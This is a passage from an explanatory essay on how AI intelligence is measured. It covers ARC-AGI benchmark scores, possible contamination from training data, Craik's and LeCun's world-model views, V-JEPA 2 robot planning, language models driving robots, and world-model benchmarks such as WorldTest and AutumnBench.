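2. For each new puzzle, the system makes extra examples by altering the demonstrations, for instance by rotating the grids.
3. It trains the model briefly on these examples, which produces a version specialised for that puzzle.
4. The specialised version predicts the output grid for the test input.

In Chollet's terms, the system produces a new skill program for every puzzle. The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% this way. Another team reached 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it could not win. Chollet and colleagues report that no system that predicted the grid directly with a frozen network scored above 11%.

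Test-time training also changed which puzzles a network could solve. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) looked at the puzzles that a program-writing system had solved. An earlier neural model that predicted grids directly solved only 42.2% of them. With their version of test-time training, the figure was 73.5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, passed the nominal human baseline. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preview version scored 76% on the semi-private set at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

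*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the cost per puzzle then fell 390-fold in one year, from $4,500 for o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. The paper attributes much of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. Its figure for o3 is less than a quarter of the $20,000 estimate, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but either figure implies a very large fall.

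### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and his collaborators had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, partly because they had found that computing power alone could be enough to solve almost half of the private puzzles in the 2020 competition. No single entry had solved more than about 20% of them, but different teams had solved different puzzles, and together they had solved 49%, mostly by brute-force program search.

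ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids and the demonstrations but has more complicated puzzles. Many combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before, or the rule changes with context. For example, the solver may have to stack shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outline. Some puzzles define their own symbols, such as a rectangle whose colour and number of holes show which colour to give every shape with the same number of holes.

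The designers also tested the puzzles on 407 people in 90-minute in-person sessions, paying each participant $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. They then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. Participants' jobs, technical experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with their results.

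ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100% because each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but no individual is known to have solved them all. Vahdati and colleagues put the average test-taker at 60%. The post on the human scores gives an estimate of 53% or less for the semi-private set, because on average about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. This estimate could understate human ability, since the fixed session length and payment per solution gave people a reason to skip hard puzzles.

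The two-solver rule also lets some very hard puzzles through. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 26%. The rule shows that people can solve a puzzle, but not that most find it easy.

The same post suggested that some puzzles might have several equally good answers, so even an ideal solver would sometimes miss the intended one. Its author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 has since passed that score, which suggests that few puzzles are too ambiguous to solve. However, a system familiar with many ARC puzzles might have learned which answers their designers tend to prefer.

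### Scores on ARC-AGI-2

The table shows how quickly AI systems caught up. The first three rows come from Chollet and colleagues, the next two from Vahdati and colleagues, and the last two from ARC Prize's results page.

| System | Period | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects | 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 (medium) | Early 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
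| GPT-5.2 Pro | Late 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The scores for the first two systems on ARC-AGI-1 differ slightly from their competition results because they come from the semi-private set.

At first, systems that did well on ARC-AGI-1 mostly did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores dropped for every type of method, and concluded that current systems had a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That conclusion now looks too strong, because GPT-6.2 scores only 2.7 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

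Part of the improvement in 2025 came from refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations and revises it. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified one such loop, built by the company Poetiq around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

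The annual competition has much tighter limits. Entries run without internet access on four graphics processors and have 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each. In the human tests, the median time for a solved test input was 2.2 minutes. The 2025 winner, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) judged that reaching the 85% target was now mainly an engineering problem, but that matching human efficiency would need new ideas.

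The engineering took one more year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in results announced on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline. The competition will not use ARC-AGI-2 again.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, where systems are tested on the semi-private puzzles. Several copies of a language model independently write programs and test them on the demonstrations, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. The model has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so Frieder had to compress it heavily to run it on the permitted hardware. The competition limits computation during the test, but a model of this size can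 contain a great deal of knowledge from earlier training.

### Millions of lookalike puzzles

Chollet designed ARC on the assumption that developers couldn't mass-produce useful practice puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how they now can. A model invents puzzles in the ARC format and solves them, and a program checks the answers. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and then repeat the process, which can yield millions of puzzles. If these cover the range of possible ARC puzzles densely enough, most hidden puzzles will resemble one from training, and the model will have little left to learn during the test.

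Keeping a test secret does not stop a memoriser that has stored all 21 routes through the blue-tile room. There are far too many possible ARC puzzles to store every answer, so a system would still have to adapt what it knew to each puzzle. But the more closely its training resembled the test, the less it would have to adapt. Chollet's formula would then give it less credit for each puzzle, as it does with the preloaded learner, but its ARC score would not change.

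ARC Prize believes that this has happened, deliberately or not, and offers one piece of evidence from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The organisers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stands for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, but we can infer little from it about how much. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much such exposure raised the scores. Published competition entries give clearer evidence that practice puzzles help. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%.

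Even if dense sampling explains much of the recent progress, the high scores show a real skill. Chen's system had no internet access, so it could not have looked up the answers to the private puzzles. To score 91.25%, it had to produce exact answers to puzzles it had not seen, from a few demonstrations of each. No neural network could do this in 2020. The scores don't show how much of the work happened during the test and how much during training, or whether a system found the rule that the puzzle's author intended.

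We can learn more about efficiency from systems that start with very little training. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, which takes about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved for systems that learn from so little data.

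Neither system relied on millions of similar puzzles, though their designers knew the ARC format well and could build that knowledge into them. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network at all. Their program searches for short rules using built-in detectors for Core Knowledge concepts, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Both systems scored much lower than GPT-6.2, but it is much clearer what prior knowledge each contained. GPT-6.2's lead could come from greater general ability, more preparation, or both.

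*ARC-AGI-3* recommends that designers make private puzzles differ in kind from any public ones. The release of ARC-AGI-2 briefly had a similar effect, when o3 scored 53% on the familiar ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 20 months after its release, when developers had had ample time to generate similar puzzles. A system's first score on a new kind of puzzle is therefore better evidence of how well it learns than a later score.

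## The world-model view: intelligence as predicting and planning with an internal model

ARC measures whether a system can solve an unfamiliar puzzle, regardless of how it works internally. The world-model view is about those internal workings. Its supporters think people cope with new situations because they can predict what an action will do before they take it, and that an intelligent machine needs the same ability.

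### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) asked how thought can predict events, such as how an engineer can know that a planned bridge will bear a train. His answer was that the engineer translates the bridge into symbols such as numbers, reasons from them to other symbols, and translates the result back into a fact about the bridge.

Some machines, such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, already did something similar. Its pulleys and levers looked nothing like the sea, but they combined oscillations of different frequencies to closely match the height of the tide. Craik called such a device a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning it works the same way in the respects that matter. People use models because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. For example, the designers of the liner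 Queen Mary tested a small model in a tank.

A printed tide table may give the same heights as Kelvin's machine for one harbour and one year, but it is only a list of results, not a model in this sense. An operator can reset the machine for another harbour, where the table is no help.

Craik hypothesized that the brain models outside events with patterns of nerve activity. An animal that can represent danger before it arrives doesn't have to learn from repeated injury. Craik called the physiological evidence scanty and acknowledged that the mind may also work in other ways. He warned that every model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis that builds on Craik, treats prediction as the core function of such models.

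### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) used Craik's idea to explain why people learn some skills quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving program may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down for a bend. LeCun argues that the teenager already has a model of how moving objects behave, learned mostly by watching.

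LeCun proposed a machine with six modules:

| Module | What it does | In the blue-tile game |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state | Finds the player's square and checks the gate |
| World model | Predicts what states would follow from a series of actions, and fills in what perception misses | Predicts that stepping on the tile will open the gate |
| Cost | Scores how undesirable a state is | Gives the exit 0 and every other square 1 |
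| Actor | Proposes actions and carries out the best ones | Tries out series of steps |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Keeps the predicted positions for comparison |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task | Makes the exit the goal |

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost plays the role of pain or hunger. LeCun keeps it fixed so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour by changing its own objective. The critic is trainable and estimates future costs.

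The machine can act in two modes, which LeCun compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In the reactive mode, a policy picks an action directly from the present state. In the deliberate mode, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the actor looks for a series with a lower cost. Deliberation takes a lot of computation, and LeCun suspects that people have only one world-model "engine", which would explain why they can focus on only one complex task at a time.

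LeCun's machine can therefore train a policy to copy the actions it found by deliberation. In the blue-tile game, a modeller who has planned the route once can store "four steps right, four steps up" and from then on act exactly like the memoriser. Unlike the memoriser, the machine still has a model to fall back on when the stored behaviour fails.

### Planning a route through the blue-tile room

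The deliberate mode is a form of model-predictive control, a long-established engineering method. Engineers traditionally wrote the model and the costs themselves, while LeCun's machine would learn the model and part of the cost. The calculation uses two formulas:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Here s[t] is the state at step t and a[t] is the action taken at that step. Pred is the world model, which predicts the next state. C is the cost of a state, T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and F is the total cost. The planner chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest F. It carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the result and plans again, which limits the effect of wrong predictions.

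Suppose a planner in the blue-tile game looks eight moves ahead and uses the costs in the table. With four possible moves at each step, it has 4^8 = 65,536 series of moves to compare. Four steps right and then four steps up cost 7, because the last of the eight states is the exit, and every other series costs 8. The planner can find this route without moving. If its model didn't include what the tile does, every series would cost 8 and the planner would have no reason to prefer any.

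If the task changes to "step on the tile and return to the start", the planner keeps its model and changes only the cost, which becomes 0 when the player is on the starting square with the gate open. The lowest-cost series is now four steps right, then four steps left.

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, presents this reuse as a main advantage of world models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from rewards through trial and error, and it generally has to learn a new policy from scratch for each new task. A world model separates knowledge of how the environment works from the choice of what to do in it. Reuse is also the best argument for the view in Chollet's terms, because the planner gains a new skill without any new experience.

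A planner can fail even with a correct model. Looking 20 moves ahead would mean comparing about a trillion series of moves, so practical planners sample only some of them, or look less far ahead and use a cost that rewards progress. Suppose the cost of each move is the number of steps left to the exit, ignoring obstacles, and the player is standing just below the closed gate. Staying there costs 2 per move. Going to the tile means first moving away from the exit, and the whole detour costs 13. A planner that looks six moves ahead stays forever, because staying costs only 12 over that span. If it looks seven moves ahead, staying costs 14, so it goes to the tile. A well-trained critic could solve this problem by giving a high cost to waiting at a closed gate.

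### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A few facts describe the blue-tile room completely, but a street contains far more detail than any planner needs. Meta AI gives the example of a driver who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. A program that predicts every pixel of a video must also predict the leaves, and it will usually get them wrong.

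LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns one part of a video into a representation, which is a set of numbers, and another encoder does the same for the next part. A predictor learns to predict the later representation from the earlier one. It doesn't have to produce a picture, so the encoders can leave out unpredictable details.

This creates a new problem, because the easiest representation to predict is one that never changes. If the encoders turned every video into the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless. The training therefore has to keep the representations informative as well as predictable. Some uncertain facts, such as whether a car will stop at a junction, are too important to leave out. The predictor handles these with an extra variable, and changing its value produces predictions of different possible futures.

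LeCun also wants to stack these predictors. At a high level, a system could predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs, then mix them and fry the batter. At a low level, it could predict how the cook's hands will move, but only a short time ahead. Plans made at the high level would set subgoals for the levels below. This was a proposal in 2022, and LeCun considered designing and training world models the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

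### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested part of this proposal on real robots. LeCun was one of the researchers. Their system worked as follows:

1. An encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden parts.
2. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video. It learned what representation follows from the present one and a movement of the gripper. The videos included failures and had no labels for the task or for success.
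3. For each test, the researchers gave the system a photograph of the goal. It tried out random series of movements in its model, kept those that ended closest to the goal's representation, and sampled new series around them.
4. The arm made the first movement of the best plan, and the system planned again.

The system chose movements that minimized the distance between the predicted final representation and the goal's representation, so it needed no reward. The arms were in two laboratories absent from the training data, and the system received no further training there. In three reaching tests, the gripper got closer to its goal with every movement and ended less than 4 cm away. The system could also grasp unfamiliar objects and move them to a new place.

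In ten trials per task, Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a policy that learned to imitate recorded robot movements, and Cosmos, a world model that generates video. All three did well at reaching and differed more when they had to handle objects. The comparison can't show how much of any difference came from planning or from abstract representations, because the systems also differed in size and training. Octo had first trained on over a million robot recordings and Cosmos on 20 million hours of video, while V-JEPA 2's predictor trained on 23,000 robot recordings.

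People also did some of the planning. For the system to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, they had to give it photographs of two subgoals, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. In LeCun's full design, the higher levels would have to find such subgoals themselves.

Sixty-two hours is impressively little robot video, but the million hours of internet video would take more than a century to watch without stopping. Chollet's formula would count any relevant content in that video as priors or experience.

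*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses representations of this kind in a world-action model. Zhu describes such models as both predicting what will happen and choosing what to do. The boundary between world model and policy is less clear in these models than in LeCun's 2022 design.

### Three claims about world models

Someone who says that intelligence depends on world models could mean any of three things:

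| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence *is* predicting and planning with a world model | A clear case that the definition puts on the wrong side |
| A world model is *necessary* for intelligence | A system that readily learns new tasks without one |
| Building a world model is the *best way* to make an intelligent machine | Another method that works better |

LeCun has made statements that fit each of these claims. On a podcast in late 2025, he said that working out what to represent in order to make predictive models is "really what intelligence is about", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he treated prediction as necessary, saying he couldn't imagine "agentic systems" that can't predict the consequences of their actions (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash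 over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The paper he co-signed with Goldfeder and others that year makes only a mild version of the third claim, since it defines intelligence by the speed of learning.

gentic.news' *Yann LeCun Redefines Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes a similar definition from a post by LeCun. There, intelligence is the ability to do new tasks with little or no training, which "points to the necessity" of world models and planning. If the quotation is accurate, LeCun's view in 2026 was that intelligence is fast adaptation and that adaptation requires a world model. This is much closer to Chollet than the podcast remark suggests.

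Oh writes that intelligence "fundamentally relies" on prediction from an internal model. Zhu more cautiously writes that a system can learn a policy without an explicit world model, but that acting well often requires it to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly.

The claim that intelligence requires a world model is easier to defend if implicit models count, and a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models then supports it. But counting implicit models also weakens LeCun's case for a separate world-model module, because a system trained in another way may develop a model without that module.

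### Whether a world model is what intelligence is

Kelvin's tide predictor contained a model and made good predictions, but few people would call it intelligent. LeCun's definition excludes it because it didn't use its predictions to plan. A car's navigation system is harder to exclude because it has a model of the roads, predicts how long each route will take and chooses the fastest. But its builders supplied the model and the method for choosing a route, and it can't learn to do anything else. To exclude it, LeCun's definition has to require learning, which brings the definition close to Chollet's.

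*Intelligence as Useful Structure*, however, objects that behavioural definitions of intelligence leave out a system's internal workings. It proposes that intelligence is the capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. This structure may be explicit or implicit.

The paper illustrates this with a small simulation. An agent sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. A rule learner stores only the relevant bit, while a memoriser stores all four combinations. Both always act correctly in training. Across 1,000 environments with up to four irrelevant bits, the rule learner's estimated success is 1.00 and the memoriser's is 0.54.

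The simulation shows that success in training is a poor measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a definition has to mention internal structure. By the paper's own measure, both agents hold one bit of useful structure. The memoriser uses more energy to learn, but the large difference between the agents is in their behaviour, specifically how well they do in new environments.

A stronger argument is that every test is finite, so a player with enough stored routes could pass it. A tester who can only watch the player has to guess how it would do in other rooms. If the tester can see that the player works out its routes from the rules of the game, the tester has good reason to expect it to succeed in rooms the test left out. This makes internal organisation valuable evidence of intelligence, even for someone who defines intelligence by what a system can learn to do.

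### Whether language models lack world models

At Davos, LeCun said current language models can't build a world model that predicts what will happen and connects cause and effect. He argued that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence, and pointed out that we still don't have domestic robots even though AI systems can pass the bar exam. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also thought AI was far from human-level, but that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough.

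Zhu explains how a language model might learn environment dynamics from text. Training consists largely of predicting the next word, and much of what people write describes actions and their consequences. A model has to predict a result to complete "she stepped on the tile and the gate…" and an action to complete "to open the gate, she stepped on the…". Training can therefore teach the model something about both dynamics and policies.

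There is now direct evidence that language models can build world models of simple environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played games without instructions. It kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take, in a compact notation it invented for the purpose. In one maze game, where it could also run code, it wrote programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. These notes and programs meet Craik's description of a model, and Astra used them to plan.

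LeCun was mainly concerned with the physical world, which is much less predictable than these games. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested this more directly by having language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, layouts and task details.

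GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models did poorly at chores that people would want a domestic robot to do. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

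Results from other robots are similarly uneven. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify exact gripper positions, which earlier language models generally left to a separate robotics model. However, the model pauses for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most robot tasks. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

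In *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 describes a failure that fits LeCun's account particularly well. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. It could make the right movement but had not identified which grip would work. In the same series of tests, four leading language models beat specialised robot policies at spatial understanding, but all four trailed one of those policies at tasks like opening doors and pouring.

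These robot tests don't settle LeCun's claim about training on text alone, because the models also process images. They don't show that his own approach would do better either, since Artificial Analysis tested only language models. A model could also succeed because of a good policy or fail because of poor control of the robot's hands.

LeCun's claim that language models can't build world models is nevertheless too strong. GPT-6 Astra built them for unfamiliar games within eight months of his remarks at Davos. It is still plausible that language models have learned less about handling physical objects than their success at other tasks would suggest, but this may not be true for long. Across the five robot benchmarks that Playground tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026.

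## Benchmarks that ask what an agent has learned about its environment

When a language model fails to load a dishwasher, the score doesn't show whether it misjudged what would happen or controlled the robot's hands badly. To tell these failures apart, researchers have built tests of what an agent knows about its environment.

### What rewards and predictions leave out

An agent can earn a reward with a stored route, as the memoriser does, or by luck. Warrier and colleagues ran a program that chose its actions at random in 43 small games. It reached the goal within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the games.

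Predicting the next frame of a video tests a world model only on recorded runs, although it seems a more direct test. A program trained only on the memoriser's winning run could predict every frame of it without connecting the gate to the tile. The mistake would show only when a player took another route. Researchers have found the same problem on a larger scale, in networks that predict accurately but have learned the wrong rules.

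Testers also can't film a real scene again with exactly one thing changed. WOVEN, a test described in 机器之心's *世界建模是跨任务可复用的独立能力吗？* (2026), therefore uses controlled examples, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A system has to predict the next state from the first state and the action, or work out the action from the two states. In other questions, it has to say what a different action would have done. Training on only 2,000 examples improved results on 22 other benchmarks, which suggests that the ability carries over to other tasks.

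### Tests that use physical video

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) lists 34 benchmarks that score a system's predictions or generated videos without letting it act. Some of them test intuitive physics. For IntPhys and its successor, IntPhys 2, researchers adapted a method psychologists use with infants. They show a system possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and check whether it can tell them apart.

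Video generators still often break physical laws. In October 2026, Einsia AI released a test with scenes such as a falling ball, a beam of light hitting a mirror and a stone inside melting ice. Current systems can make such scenes look sharp and move smoothly, but the best score was only 57, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考* (2026).

*Dual Exam* (2026) tests the choice of actions separately from the prediction of their results. It also includes a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose up to 20 actions in each of 150 cases and the video generator Seedance 2.5 produced the scenes that followed. The score for keeping the state of the world consistent averaged 26.6% over ten scenarios and reached only 39.5% in the best one.

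These results count against the idea that a good video generator is already a good world model. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, because a system could represent correctly how a ball falls and still draw the fall badly. V-JEPA 2, which planned the movements of a robot arm, can't be tested on video generation because it predicts representations rather than producing pictures.

### Games that nobody has played before

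A video of a falling ball tests knowledge that a system probably acquired long before the test. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how quickly an agent builds a new model when it meets something unfamiliar. Chollet co-wrote the paper, which applies his concern with efficient learning to world models.

Ying and colleagues distinguish a model of one environment, such as a mental map of New York, from abstract knowledge that applies in many places, such as how physical objects behave. Abstract knowledge makes some models of a new environment more plausible than others before the agent has seen anything there. In simplified form:

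P(model | observations) ∝ P(observations | model) × P(model | abstract knowledge)

Suppose a player has seen the gate in the blue-tile room open on the fourth move. Based on other games, the player thinks the tile is four times as likely as a timer to be the cause. The winning run is equally probable under both explanations, so repeating it leaves the odds at four to one. The player then resets the room and walks back and forth for four moves without touching the tile. The gate stays shut, which rules out a four-move timer.

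In Chollet's terms, the abstract knowledge is part of the player's priors, and the observations are experience. An agent that chooses good experiments needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

The paper sets three requirements for the games in such a test:

- Their structure has to be new. The player must discover hidden rules, which may change during play, so a new layout of a familiar game isn't enough.
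- Average people should be able to learn them easily, because the aim is to measure adaptation of a human kind.
- They should call for different kinds of model and different ways of learning. One game might depend on physics and another on guessing a rival's intentions, and the player might get instructions, a demonstration or no help at all.

The first two requirements are in tension. A game that people find intuitive must draw on what they already know, so it can't be entirely new to them, and it will favour machines that have absorbed a lot of human knowledge.

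Because no game stays new for long, Ying and colleagues recommend a continual supply of new ones. Designers could have language models alter the rules of existing games and have people check the results. To measure learning, they suggest giving agents a fixed number of attempts, or counting the attempts an agent needs to match an average person. They also want researchers to study how agents explore and, where possible, to inspect the internal models that agents form. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure the quality of these models directly.

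### How WorldTest works

Warrier and colleagues avoid that difficulty by not looking inside the agent. Their protocol, WorldTest, judges a world model by what the agent can do with it, so people, neural networks and ordinary programs can all take the same test. It has five steps:

1. The tester tells the agent what type of problem to expect, but not the problem itself.
2. The agent explores a base environment with no goal and no reward. It can reset the environment to its starting state as often as it likes.
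3. When the agent decides that it is ready, the tester picks a problem and turns the base environment into a challenge environment.
4. The agent acts in the challenge environment.
5. The tester scores what the agent did.

The third step is a mathematical function:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M is the base environment, with its states, actions, observations and rules but no reward. ξ is the particular problem, which the tester draws from a set of possible problems. The function τ, which is different for each type of problem, takes M and ξ and produces a challenge environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H.

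While it explores, the agent knows the type of problem it will face (τ) but not the specifics (ξ), so it has to learn whatever might help with any problem of that type, not just a route to one goal. Some earlier benchmarks also let agents explore without a reward, but then tested them in the same environment. In WorldTest, the challenge environment can have different rules.

### Three problems in the blue-tile room

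AutumnBench, the first benchmark built on WorldTest, has three types of problem. In one, masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a recorded run in which part of the grid is covered towards the end. It must then pick, from six options, what the covered part of the last frame contains.

In the blue-tile room, the run could be three steps right, two up, one right and one up, with the gate and the square below it covered. The six options combine an open or closed gate with a player in the gateway, below it or in neither place. The player never touched the tile, so the gate is closed and the player is stuck below it. Someone who had seen only winning runs might well expect the gate to be open and the player to be passing through it.

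In change detection, the agent acts in a version of the environment where one rule changes, and has to name the first step at which the change shows. For example, the gate in the blue-tile game might need two visits to the tile. If the player begins with four steps right, the change shows on move 4, when the gate stays closed. The modeller would answer 4 and the memoriser 7.

The correct step earns 1 point, as does the step before it, and any earlier answer earns nothing. If the change shows at step c and the agent gives a later step t, the score depends on the ratio x = t ÷ c:

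score = 1.377 ÷ (1 − x·e^(−x)) − 1.178

For the memoriser, x is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 and the score is 0.80, which is generous for an agent that missed the change when it happened. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer. In games with an element of chance, a change counts only when the agent sees something that was impossible under the old rules, not merely unlikely.

In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given state and can no longer reset. The target could again be a closed gate with the player just below it. The modeller avoids the tile by walking two steps up and then four right. The memoriser starts with four steps right, which opens the gate permanently and puts the target out of reach.

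### People and models on AutumnBench

AutumnBench has 43 games, each with one problem of each type, for 129 problems in total. The games use grids of up to 25 by 25 squares. Some resemble Atari or board games, while others imitate things like plants growing or people building sandcastles. In one game, the player searches for buried treasure with a sensor that gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest piece. Seventeen of the games involve chance.

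Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and gave each of them five problems of one type, so about 20 people tried each problem. They tested five AI models from 2025 in the same way, but with a text version of the grid, and later added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026.

| Model | Masked-frame prediction | Planning | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |
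| o3 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% |

Over all 129 problems, Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% and o3, the best of the 2025 models, scored 27.5%. The human score was 90.2%, and people did better than all five 2025 models on every type of problem.

The human score is the 80th-percentile score on each problem, not the average. Answers varied widely, which the researchers put down largely to differences in effort, so they chose this percentile to represent an engaged person. On a problem with a score of 0 or 1, five successes among 20 people are therefore enough for a human score of 1. If 20 people guessed at random on every masked-frame problem, the human score would still be 1 on about 23% of them. The models had one attempt at each problem,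 so the gap between a model and a typical person is smaller than the reported gap, though probably still large.

Some of the models' scores are no better than a player could get without learning anything. Guessing scores 17% on masked-frame prediction, close to Qwen's 19.5%. The random program scores 40% on planning, higher than every 2025 model, although it had up to 1,000 steps and the models probably used far fewer. Claude 4 Sonnet's record of a whole problem, for example, could hold at most about 50 grids of the usual size on average.

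A player who knows nothing can also score points on change detection. The random program triggered the rule change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average. If it always gave its last step as the answer, it would earn at least 0.2 in those cases, or about 16% overall. Three of the five 2025 models scored lower.

Knowing a game's rules isn't enough for a high score on AutumnBench. Warrier and colleagues gave a program the actual code of each game, which amounts to a perfect world model. The program planned by searching up to ten moves ahead and looked for rule changes by making random moves and comparing the results with the original game. It scored well below the human baseline on all three types of problem. AutumnBench therefore measures both how good an agent's world model is and how well the agent uses it.

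Some evidence suggests that AutumnBench scores predict other abilities. The six models ranked in a similar order on AutumnBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings). Their AutumnBench ranking had little relation to their ranking on a mathematics competition (0.26). Both correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only six models.

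### How people and models explored

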